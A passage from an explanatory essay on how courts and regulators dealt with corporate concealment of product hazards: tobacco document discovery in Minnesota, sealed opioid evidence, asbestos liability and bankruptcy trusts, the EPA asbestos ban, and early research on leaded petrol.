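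One of these was "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", a 1955 report by Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds scientist. It was logged as work done at the legal department's request to help the lawyers give advice. When a lawyer asked Frank Colby, another Reynolds scientist, whether he had written his analyses for the whole company, he replied under oath that the work "was channeled through the lawyers". The Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry presented as an independent body, had a similar arrangement. According to a document from Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, a special project that the council's scientific director disliked became a lawyers' project. The industry then claimed privilege for the results.

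Minnesota argued that most of this was science, which does not become legal advice when someone posts it to a lawyer. For the rest it relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which the privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. (The exception concerns future wrongdoing. A client who confesses a past fraud to a lawyer is still protected.) In this case the test had four steps:

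1. The state had to give a reasonable person grounds to believe that the documents might contain evidence of a crime or fraud. That allowed the court to look at them in private.
2. It then had to make a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence of fraud to stand if the companies offered no answer.
3. The companies could rebut that case before a special master, Mark Gehan, whom the judge had appointed to review the documents.
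4. Gehan asked whether fraud was more likely than not, and whether the lawyers' work had furthered it or was closely related to it.

Fitzpatrick ruled on 9 May 1997 that the state had passed the second step. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The companies denied that they had used lawyers to hide research.

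Fitzpatrick estimated that one person would need more than six years to read 150,000 documents at five minutes each. Gehan therefore sorted them by subject, drew random samples and ruled on whole categories. When the companies learned which documents he had drawn, they dropped their privilege claims over many of them. Gehan kept those documents in the samples because removing them would have made the remaining claims look better than they were. In February 1998, during the trial, he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, mostly about scientific research and public statements on health.

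The companies objected that they were entitled to a ruling on each document. They had a point, since some of the 39,000 may have contained real legal advice, and publication can't be undone. But requiring individual review would reward defendants for claiming privilege more often. The Minnesota Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility", though it declined to rule on whether Gehan's method was proper. The companies also accused the state of selecting only incriminating papers. Gehan replied that the companies had the whole archive and had offered nothing from it to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

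On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the state received the documents. The companies settled on 8 May, just before the case would have gone to the jury.

### From the settlement to signs in shops

The companies agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. They also agreed to take down cigarette billboards in the state and to stop making material misrepresentations. The settlement kept the documents open to the public for ten years in depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. No jury gave a verdict on the evidence. The companies said they had settled because they could not get a fair trial, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008).

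The trial also affected a much larger deal, in which the companies had agreed in June 1997 to settle the claims of 40 states for more than $368 billion. Collins (1998), a reporter for Minnesota Public Radio, described in *Tobacco* how that deal lost momentum and collapsed once the trial began. The Master Settlement Agreement, a $206 billion deal with 46 states, replaced it in November 1998. It too required the companies to publish documents. *Open doorway to truth* (2009), a retrospective on the Minnesota case, put the total released at about 70 million pages.

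The federal government's racketeering suit went to trial in 2004. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had lied for decades about the risks of smoking. She issued a permanent injunction against further denials because, according to the Justice Department, she thought they were "reasonably likely" to continue without one. The correction lag was therefore 53 years for the denials about lung cancer, counted from Teague's survey, and 45 years for those about addiction, counted from Ellis's note.

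Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections. The first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *History of the Racketeering Lawsuit Against the Tobacco Industry* (2024). Tobacco Control Laws, a database of court cases, shows that the companies fought for 16 years against the order to put signs in shops. By the time the signs went up in nearly 200,000 shops in October 2023, most of the people who had started smoking when the companies first denied the link had died. The signs could come down at the end of June 2025.

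### Did the documents reduce smoking?

*Open doorway to truth* concludes that the Minnesota settlement "ultimately forced the industry to change its business practices". That is true of billboards and public denials. Whether it also reduced smoking is harder to say. The federal government's National Health Interview Survey gives these figures:

| Year | US adults who smoked |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% |
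| 1990 | 25.5% |
| 1998 | 24.1% |
| 2018 | 13.7% |

Smoking fell by 43% in the 33 years before the settlements, when hardly anyone outside the companies had seen the documents. The Surgeon General's 1964 report came at the start of that decline. Elias and colleagues attribute the large fall of the 1970s and 1980s to growing scientific evidence and effective media campaigns. They think high taxes, smoke-free rules and advertising restrictions also helped from the 1980s on.

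Smoking then fell by another 43% in 20 years. In percentage points, the pace was about the same in both periods, at just over half a point a year, but the smoking rate had barely changed between 1990 and 1998. The documents are one possible reason the decline resumed.

Price is a better explanation for the decline in smoking. The largest manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, when a pack cost a little over $2. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%, so this increase alone should have cut it by about 8%. States raised their taxes repeatedly over the following decade, the federal government raised its tax in 2009, and bans on smoking in restaurants and bars spread across the country.

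The documents contributed to the price rise by making the lawsuits more dangerous to the companies. But Mississippi, Florida and Texas had settled before the 39,000 withheld documents came out, so the threat of liability was already pushing the companies to settle. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of that threat on prices from the effect of the documents.

The documents probably did more to change how governments treated the industry. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits them with helping to start negotiations for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and with the treaty's Article 5.3, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. But Britain made health warnings compulsory in 1991, before the documents came out, because of a European directive.

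On this evidence, discovery ended the denials and may have sped up a decline in smoking that science, taxes and smoking bans had started.

### What stays hidden

The tobacco archive is the largest of its kind, but it still has gaps. The companies continue to withhold some papers as privileged or as trade secrets, and others may no longer exist. In 1986 a BAT lawyer told a meeting that the chairman did not want the company to be seen adopting a destruction policy just as litigation became likely. Those present agreed instead on a "spring clean" of loose papers, which could include destroying earlier drafts. A Reynolds memo included a promise to remove certain research reports from the files if defending lawsuits required it. Ciresi and colleagues quote both documents, though neither shows how much the companies destroyed.

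Few product cases end with a public archive. Until the 1980s, American lawyers generally had to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it. Rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s made the exchange private, as Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) explains. A document now becomes public mainly when a lawyer attaches it to a motion or uses it at trial. Nearly all cases end before trial, and a judge can seal a document even after a lawyer has used it in either way.

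Reuters tried to measure how often judges seal health and safety information. Its reporters reviewed the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product-liability suits in federal court over the previous 20 years, which covered nearly 250,000 individual cases. They found such information under seal in 55 of the 115 (Claims Journal, 2019). Judges are supposed to weigh secrecy against the public interest and explain their decision. Levine and Girion (2019), two of the reporters, told Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* that judges gave no explanation in 85% of the cases with sealed safety information. The reporters inferred what was under seal from unredacted passages and other public filings. They counted only clear instances, so 55 may be too low, but the count does not establish that the sealed papers proved a defect.

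In the opioid litigation, a court seal kept evidence about OxyContin from doctors for more than a decade. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 over its marketing of the drug as a painkiller that lasted twelve hours. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the company's internal papers could convince a jury that the marketing was deceptive, but he kept them sealed. Purdue settled for $10 million, and the papers went into a courthouse vault. They recorded that the drug often wore off early and that sales staff then steered doctors towards larger doses. Doctors learned this in 2016, when the *Los Angeles Times* published leaked copies. Reuters counts 245,000 overdose deaths in the intervening years, but that figure is a poor measure of the harm caused by secrecy because it includes deaths from heroin and from other companies' drugs.

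Defenders of confidentiality say it gets cases settled. West Virginia's chief deputy attorney general told Reuters that the state had agreed to the seal to get the evidence it needed without a long fight. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, said that overburdened judges are "all too happy" when the lawyers finally agree on something. Some information also deserves protection, such as medical records and real trade secrets.

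This is a good argument for letting the two sides exchange documents in private. Without that assurance, more defendants would contest every document, as the tobacco companies did. The argument is much weaker once a judge has relied on a document to decide a case. The parties and the court gain from a quick settlement, but secrecy endangers customers who have not been hurt yet and have no lawyer in the case. The plaintiff's lawyer cannot easily speak for them, because legal ethics require her to put her client first.

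Opponents of limits on sealing court records long cited Arthur Miller, a law professor who wrote in 1991 that nobody had data showing that court secrecy endangered the public. Miller told Reuters that its analysis of sealing helped fill that gap. The analysis fills only part of the gap, because it measures how common sealing is, not how many injuries it causes.

A less drastic reform is to let lawyers show safety evidence to regulators while it stays hidden from everyone else. In 2010 a lawyer suing Purdue in Mississippi asked permission to send 21 internal documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the judge refused. The federal road safety agency published guidance in 2016 on how judges could allow this kind of sharing. The next year it opened an investigation of Goodyear motor-home tires, and said it could do so partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records.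 As of 2019, the FDA had issued no similar guidance.

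## Asbestos: liability, bankruptcy and the compensation trusts

Asbestos companies began losing in court 25 years before the tobacco companies settled, and they lost the early cases on published evidence. About a hundred American companies have since gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos claims. The trusts that took over their debts have paid millions of claims, usually at a small fraction of their value. Yet the United States did not ban the last asbestos imports until 2024.

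### Two diseases with different dates

Asbestos dust causes cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Outsiders knew about asbestosis before they knew about the cancer. Two decades after Lucy Deane's warning of 1898, an American journal described X-ray changes in 15 people exposed to asbestos. Insurers in the United States and Canada soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. Doctors named the disease in the 1920s. By 1930 British government investigators had examined 363 asbestos textile workers and found scarring in about a quarter of them.

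Two letters from October 1935 are the clearest early evidence of what American manufacturers believed about asbestosis. The editor of a trade magazine, *Asbestos*, wanted to publish on the disease, which the companies had asked the magazine to avoid. Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. Neither man questioned that it was real. If these letters mark first internal knowledge, the concealment lag for asbestosis is minus 37 years. Doctors had been publishing on the disease for years, but few workers read medical journals, so silence in the trade press mattered more to workers.

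It is harder to date when the companies knew that asbestos could cause cancer. In 1936 Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and several other companies agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for animal experiments, on condition that they would decide what it published. In 1943 Leroy Gardner, the laboratory's director, reported to Brown that nine of eleven mice that had breathed long asbestos fibres had developed lung tumours. Gardner suspected that the strain was unusually prone to tumours and wanted to repeat the work, but he died in 1946.

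The laboratory sent the companies a draft report in September 1948. In a letter to Brown that October, Keasbey & Mattison (1948), another manufacturer, called the tumour experiments inconclusive and asked for the whole paragraph on tumours, headed "Neoplasm", to be deleted. It also said the report belonged to the companies that had paid for it. Company representatives arranged to meet in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November. The version published in 1951 left out the tumours.

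"Inconclusive" was a fair description of a result from eleven mice. Researchers usually repeat an inconclusive experiment, but readers of the 1951 paper had no way of knowing about this one.

Other evidence became public at about the same time. Germany began compensating workers who had both asbestosis and lung cancer in 1943. In 1949 Britain's chief inspector of factories reported that 13% of people who had died with asbestosis also had lung cancer, compared with about 1% of those who had died with silicosis, a similar disease caused by stone dust. It is uncertain whether Brown believed Gardner's result. If he did, the concealment lag for cancer is between zero and six years.

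In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll removed most of the remaining doubt that asbestos caused lung cancer. He followed 113 men who had worked in a British asbestos factory for at least twenty years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.8. American asbestos use did not peak until 1973, 18 years later.

### The insulation workers

Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, studied the men who installed asbestos insulation rather than the factory workers who made it. He, Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond used the membership rolls of a union in New York and New Jersey to identify 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943, and traced them to the end of 1962. By then 255 had died, 45 of them from cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with an expected 6.6. Four of the dead had mesothelioma, a cancer so rare that most doctors never saw a case.

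The design avoided two of the problems that had weakened the first study of vinyl chloride workers. Every man had started at least twenty years before the study ended, so recent hires could not dilute the result. The union kept the records, so Selikoff did not need any company's permission. He published in 1964 and led an international conference on asbestos in New York that October. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* reports a later follow-up of 17,800 members of the insulators' union between 1967 and 1979. The follow-up found about four times the expected lung cancer and 236 mesotheliomas in men up to age 80.

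Insulators also had a legal advantage over factory workers. American workers' compensation laws give injured employees modest fixed payments, and in return employees generally cannot sue their employer. Insulators mostly worked for contractors, so they could still sue the companies that made the insulation.

Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas for 33 years when he sued eleven manufacturers in 1969. He had asbestosis and then mesothelioma, and died before the trial. A jury awarded about $79,000. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the award. It held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so manufacturers had to keep up with medical research and warn users of the dangers it revealed. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the latest asbestos ruling, describes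 *Borel* as the start of modern asbestos litigation.

The same court had ruled against Lartigue, a smoker, ten years earlier under much the same test of foreseeability, but Borel's lawyers could cite forty years of published research on asbestosis. Borel's diseases had hardly any cause other than asbestos, so he had little trouble proving that it had made him ill, whereas Lartigue had lung cancer, which has several causes. No one could argue that Borel had chosen to breathe the dust after reading a warning, because the manufacturers printed none until 1964.

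Plaintiffs began suing before the companies' secrets came out. Raybestos-Manhattan produced the Simpson letters in discovery in New Jersey in 1977, 42 years after Simpson wrote them. The following year, a South Carolina judge read them and ordered a new trial in a case that the manufacturers had won. The letters gave juries a reason to add punitive damages, which made the companies' losses larger and harder to predict.

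### A solvent company files for bankruptcy

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy on 26 August 1982 with a net worth of about $1.1 billion. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits and, according to a forecast it had commissioned, could expect 52,000 more. At roughly $40,000 each, those future cases would cost about $2 billion. Accounting rules require a company to record a probable loss once it can estimate the amount, so recording the future cases could have wiped out the company's net worth long before it had to pay them.

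American bankruptcy law does not require a company to be insolvent when it files. Claimants asked the court to dismiss the Johns-Manville case as an abuse, but Judge Burton Lifland refused in 1984.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Weinstein and Lifland (2002), two judges who supervised the case, wrote in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* that victims waited about seven years for compensation. Mesothelioma usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis, so most of the patients who had it in 1982 must have died without being compensated.

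The plan that ended the bankruptcy created the Manville Trust to pay people with asbestos diseases. A court order sent all present and future injury claims to the trust and protected the company and its insurers from them. Austern (2002), the trust's general counsel, told the US Senate that the trust started in November 1988 with $2.05 billion in company shares, debt, insurance money and cash. The company kept making building materials. Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001, and most of the price went to the trust, which was by then the main shareholder.

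The trust ran out of money within two years. By March 1990 it had settled about 22,000 claims for about $940 million, an average of $42,000 each, and another 130,000 people were waiting. The courts halted payments, and a special master found the trust "deeply insolvent". By September 2005 it had received more than 690,000 claims, according to its finance chief (Lederer 2005), ten times the number of lawsuits that Johns-Manville had faced or forecast in 1982.

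The failure strengthens the best argument for putting a solvent company into bankruptcy. Because asbestos diseases appear years after exposure, a company that pays every judgment in full as it arrives may have nothing left for later claimants. But the forecast used to justify the filing was far too low, and people who were already ill had to wait for a plan based on it.

### How a trust pays a claim

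Congress wrote the Manville arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code in 1994 as section 524(g). A company can transfer its asbestos debts to a trust, which it must fund partly with its own shares or debt, and a court can then order all present and future claimants to seek payment only from the trust. At least 75% of the claimants who vote must approve. The court must appoint a representative for people who have not yet fallen ill, and the trust must treat present and future claims of the same kind in substantially the same way. The order can also protect others who have not filed for bankruptcy, such as insurers and parent companies.

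Most trusts then pay claims by formula:

1. The claimant submits a diagnosis and evidence of exposure to the company's products. For the Manville Trust, the exposure must date from before the end of 1982.
2. The trust assigns the claim a scheduled value for that disease. Manville's 2002 schedule ran from $600 for the mildest conditions to $350,000 for mesothelioma. A claimant with an unusual case can ask for individual review.
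3. The trust multiplies that value by its payment percentage, which is the share of every claim that it thinks it can afford.

The scheduled values come from what similar cases used to settle for. The Celotex Asbestos Trust, which pays claims against another bankrupt manufacturer, bases its offers on the company's settlements before its bankruptcy. The payment percentage is approximately:

```
payment percentage = assets available / value of all claims expected
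```

In 2005 the Manville Trust had about $1.7 billion left and was paying claimants 5% of the value of their claims. Ignoring investment returns and running costs, that implies expected claims of about $34 billion.

The percentage changes as forecasts change. Manville paid 10% from 1995, 5% from 2001 and 7.5% in 2013. In 2025 it paid 5.1%, according to Gori Law's *Asbestos Trust Fund Payouts for Mesothelioma Victims*, a law firm's guide. A person with mesothelioma therefore received:

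```
$350,000 × 0.051 = $17,850
```

The scheduled value for mesothelioma has not risen since 2002. After inflation, $17,850 in 2025 was worth about as much as $10,000 in 2002.

Most workers handled several companies' products and can claim from several trusts. The Bondex trust values a mesothelioma claim at $80,000 and pays 22% of that, so a worker who qualified would get $17,600 on top of any payments from other trusts. The percentage varies widely between trusts: Drugwatch, a site for claimants, lists 60% for DII Industries and around 4% for Owens Corning and Fibreboard in 2025.

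### Who gets the money

The trust had only the money that the bankruptcy plan gave it, so paying some people more would have left others with less. Five per cent of a claim's value is still hard to call compensation, but the way trusts divide the money is a stronger reason for complaint than the low payments.

In 2001, 94% of new claims on the Manville Trust were for conditions other than cancer. Many of these claimants had marks on an X-ray but no trouble breathing. Their claims were small, but there were so many that cancer patients' share of the trust's payments fell from about 44% in the late 1990s to 24% after 2000. In 2002, Weinstein and Lifland approved a new schedule that favoured the sickest claimants and required better medical evidence. Claimants with mild disease can still outvote the rest when a company proposes a trust. *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans* (2006) notes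 that some law firms represent only people with cancer, while others mostly represent people without it.

More than half of the money spent on asbestos claims has gone to legal costs. RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion by the end of 2002, of which claimants kept 42%. Defence costs took 31%, and claimants' lawyers and other expenses took 27%. Trusts are cheaper than lawsuits because nobody has to argue each case before a jury. The Manville Trust also caps lawyers' fees at 25%, which would leave the mesothelioma claimant above with about $13,400.

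The most serious evidence of doubtful claims came from Garlock, a gasket maker that filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Judge George Hodges let the company investigate 15 mesothelioma cases it had already settled, and in 2014 he ruled that the plaintiffs' lawyers had withheld evidence in all 15. The average plaintiff had admitted exposure to about two bankrupt companies' products while suing Garlock, then claimed against about 19 such companies' trusts. Hodges put Garlock's remaining liability at $125 million; the claimants' representatives had asked for at least $1 billion.

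The plaintiffs in those cases had mesothelioma, but Hodges found that their lawyers had made Garlock's share of the responsibility look larger than it was. Claimants' lawyers reply that the 15 cases were not a random sample, and that a trust accepts weaker evidence of exposure than a jury would. The federal Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that none of the trust officials it interviewed had found fraud in their audits. This is only mildly reassuring, because trusts check claims against their own rules and do not normally compare them with what claimants told a court. Garlock eventually agreed to pay $480 million, nearly four times Hodges's estimate, although it may have paid part of that to end the uncertainty about its liability.

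Shelley, Cohn and Arnold, writing on behalf of solvent defendants' interests, argued that many trusts deliberately make it hard to find out who has claimed what, which lets claimants recover twice for the same injury. The obvious remedy is for courts and trusts to share records. Johnson & Johnson, Dow and other defendants tried to stop several trusts from deleting decades of old claims, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in July 2026 (Law360, *Del. Supreme Court Ends J&J Bid To Preserve Asbestos Data*).

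### Bankruptcy without the bankrupt company

Johns-Manville put its whole business under the court's control, but several companies have since sought bankruptcy protection without doing so. In a "Texas two-step", a company uses Texas law to split itself in two. One new company gets the business, while the other gets the asbestos lawsuits and a promise of funding, and only the second files for bankruptcy.

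In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc lawsuits into a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. Plaintiffs say the talc contained asbestos, and the company denies that its talc caused cancer. An appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy case in 2023 because the subsidiary could call on about $61.5 billion from its parent and was not in financial distress. A second attempt failed the same year, and Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed a third in March 2025 (Reuters, *US judge rejects J&J's $10 billion baby powder settlement*).

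The third plan depended on claimants' votes. Lopez criticized an unreasonably short voting period and other irregularities, all of which he said were intended "to get to 75% at any cost", as quoted by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Lopez also objected that the plan would have released other companies from the claims of people who had not agreed to it. The Supreme Court had generally forbidden such releases in 2024, in Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy, but left section 524(g) in place for asbestos.

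Other two-steps have lasted much longer. Georgia-Pacific moved its asbestos lawsuits into a company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. Nearly nine years later, claimants were still waiting for settlements (Law360, *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11*). They asked the court to put an independent trustee in charge, but the judge refused in August 2026 (Weston, 2026, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families*). In the six-year-old case of DBMP, a similar company, another judge has called for a trial on whether the split was a fraudulent transfer, one that unfairly puts assets beyond creditors' reach. ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value* explains that the promise of funding may count in the company's favour.

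A company that uses the two-step has little reason to settle quickly, because its business keeps operating while the lawsuits against it are paused. Johns-Manville had more reason to settle because its own business was in bankruptcy too. Defenders of the two-step say that a trust pays people more evenly than juries do, and without endangering a healthy business, which may be true once the trust exists.

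### The ban came last

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban nearly all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The law at the time required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection, and the court found that the agency had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. The judges also objected to the cost, which for some products came to $200–300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years.

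The benefits of a ban looked small partly because asbestos use had already fallen so far. According to the US Geological Survey, American use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, a drop of 93%. Workplace dust limits, which the government introduced in the early 1970s and tightened repeatedly, had made asbestos more expensive to use, and liability had made it financially risky to sell. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall, but no manufacturer could reverse either on its own, so 1989 is a reasonable date for effective remedy in the United States. That gives a response lag of 91 years for asbestosis.

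| Event | Years after 1935 (asbestosis) | Years after 1943 (cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973: appeals court upholds manufacturers' liability | 38 | 30 |
| 1988: Manville Trust starts processing claims | 53 | 45 |
| 1989: use is down 93% from its peak | 54 | 46 |
| 2024: EPA bans the remaining uses of white asbestos | 89 | 81 |

People harmed by asbestos could win compensation before a ban because a court in an injury case considers one person's illness and the companies that may have caused it. But to ban a product, the EPA had to justify the cost of removing it from the whole economy.

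Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind American industry still imported. Some plants in the chlorine industry, the main user, have up to twelve years to replace their equipment. In June 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule, and the Fifth Circuit put the lawsuits over it on hold. Three weeks after the announcement, the EPA decided not to reconsider it (Borst 2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*).

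The case returned to court on 1 June 2026. Chemical companies' associations argued that the ban went too far, while a union, firefighters and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. The judges asked almost entirely about standing, the requirement that whoever sues has suffered an injury or is about to. On 19 November they dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had proved standing (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*).

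The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. The chemical associations lost partly because they had devoted one sentence to standing and had not shown which companies were their members. The court might have struck down the ban if it had ruled on its lawfulness. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* that another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, in September.

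The firefighters had filed their evidence on time. They cited federal data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but Gelman reports that the court considered their risk too speculative to count as an injury. Firefighters breathe asbestos when old buildings burn, and the 2024 rule does not cover the asbestos already in those buildings. By the time a firefighter is diagnosed, the exposure that caused the disease will usually be decades in the past.

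## Independent scientists and regulators: leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS

Outside scientists studying leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS at first had nothing comparable to the union records that let Irving Selikoff count deaths among asbestos insulators. DuPont profited from all three products, so differences between companies explain little of why the products' histories diverged. Governments agreed to control CFCs 13 years after scientists first suspected they were harmful. Leaded petrol lasted about 60 years in the United States after the first public warnings. American manufacturers gave up PFOA, the PFAS once used to make Teflon, 45 years after a DuPont employee recorded that it was toxic.

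### Research with a veto

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped engines from knocking. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that lead was already a notorious poison and that scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to warn GM about the additive. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk to the public in December 1922, Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that GM had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

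GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to produce data. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces how the contract changed. In 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM could comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, gained the right to approve them.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published its finding, based on animal experiments, that exhaust from leaded petrol posed little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the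 experimenters had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that the country needed leaded petrol and had no substitute for it. But Midgley himself had written three years earlier that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking, and other companies were selling such blends. Lead was cheaper because a penny's worth treated a gallon, while alcohol had to make up 10–20% of the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the companies to prove the additive harmless before they sold it. Most of the public health officials present thought it unfair to ban a product without proof of harm. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university experts investigated.

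Over seven months, the committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, others who did not, and men from two dusty lead factories for comparison. It found no obvious poisoning among the drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. But the drivers had used the fuel for only two years, and the committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research.

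Ethyl paid for the research instead, and for the next forty years most research on lead came from Robert Kehoe, who was both Ethyl's medical director and the head of a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was a natural part of the body. He held that lead was harmless below a threshold, which his laboratory put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults. But finding lead in everyone does not show that it is natural if they have all lived among sources of it. To test his conclusion, Kehoe would have needed people or materials that industrial lead had never reached.

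### Patterson's baseline and the EPA's case

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution by accident while trying to work out the age of the earth from the decay of uranium into lead. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory clean enough to exclude it. He then saw that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

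Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and thought it so wrong that the journal should print it for others to demolish. Patterson lost research funding, and oil executives on his university's board pressed for his dismissal. Later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediment supported Patterson. Few other laboratories could have done this work much earlier because, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, instruments that could measure small amounts of lead became widely available only around 1970.

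Yet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deliberately left Patterson's research out of its case against leaded petrol. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule as junior EPA staff, give two reasons in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Patterson had shown that people were absorbing far more lead than was natural, but not how much of it came from each gram in petrol. The industry had also attacked him so heavily that a court might have struck down a rule based on his work.

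The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation that predicted the lead in people's blood from the lead in the air. Both independent scientists and the industry criticized the equation. The agency then published seven questions and asked researchers everywhere for evidence. The answers shifted its attention to dust, because exhaust left lead on the ground near busy roads and small children swallowed it. The EPA also had an official expert report but did not rely on it. Several members of the panel behind the report had ties to the oil and lead industries.

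The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued to force the EPA to decide. The judges gave the agency 30 days, and on 6 December 1973 the EPA issued a rule meant to cut lead emissions from cars by 60–65% by 1980. Ethyl sued and won in January 1975. The full appeals court reversed that decision in March 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act let the agency act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, which was much the same argument Henderson had lost 51 years earlier.

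### Needleman's teeth

The best-known study of lead and children came too late to influence the 1973 rule. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had no symptoms. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, so he used milk teeth, which store lead as they grow. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, teachers in two Massachusetts towns collected teeth from first and second graders and rated the children's behaviour using eleven questions.

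In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), Needleman and his colleagues compared 58 children with high tooth lead (at least 27 parts per million) and 100 children with low lead (under 5.1). The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. None of 39 other variables explained these differences. Teachers' ratings of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed also worsened steadily as tooth lead rose.

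Comparing the two extremes makes a difference easier to find in a small study, but it leaves out the children in the middle. The teachers' ratings partly fill that gap. A single study of this kind also can't rule out unmeasured differences between the families. Some earlier evidence supported the finding. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) reported lower scores on part of an IQ test among 46 symptom-free children who lived near a smelter and had high blood lead. A later review of many studies, *Environmental lead and children's intelligence*, estimated that children with twice as much lead in their bodies score one or two IQ points lower, a difference too small for a parent or doctor to notice in one child.

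In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and an EPA advisory panel dismissed the charge. A second investigation, in 1991, also cleared him. According to Kovarik, the idea for it came from a law firm that represented Ethyl.

The phase-down produced stronger evidence than anyone had when it began. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead in Americans' blood fell in parallel with the lead in their petrol. The phase-down also let researchers study the effects of lead below 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Nobody could do this before, because nearly all American children had more than that.

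### How much did catalytic converters do?

Lead also ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean other pollutants from exhaust. In 1970 GM announced that it would fit converters to new cars and that petrol would therefore have to be unleaded. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer made money from the additive. A separate EPA rule required filling stations to stock unleaded petrol for these cars, and the converters first appeared in the 1975 models.

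It is tempting to conclude that converters removed the lead and health science merely took the credit. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. In 1985, after ten years of cars with converters, 40% of petrol sold was still leaded. If that 40% had kept the 1973 average, the figure for all petrol would have been:

```
0.40 × 2.2 = 0.88 grams per gallon
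```

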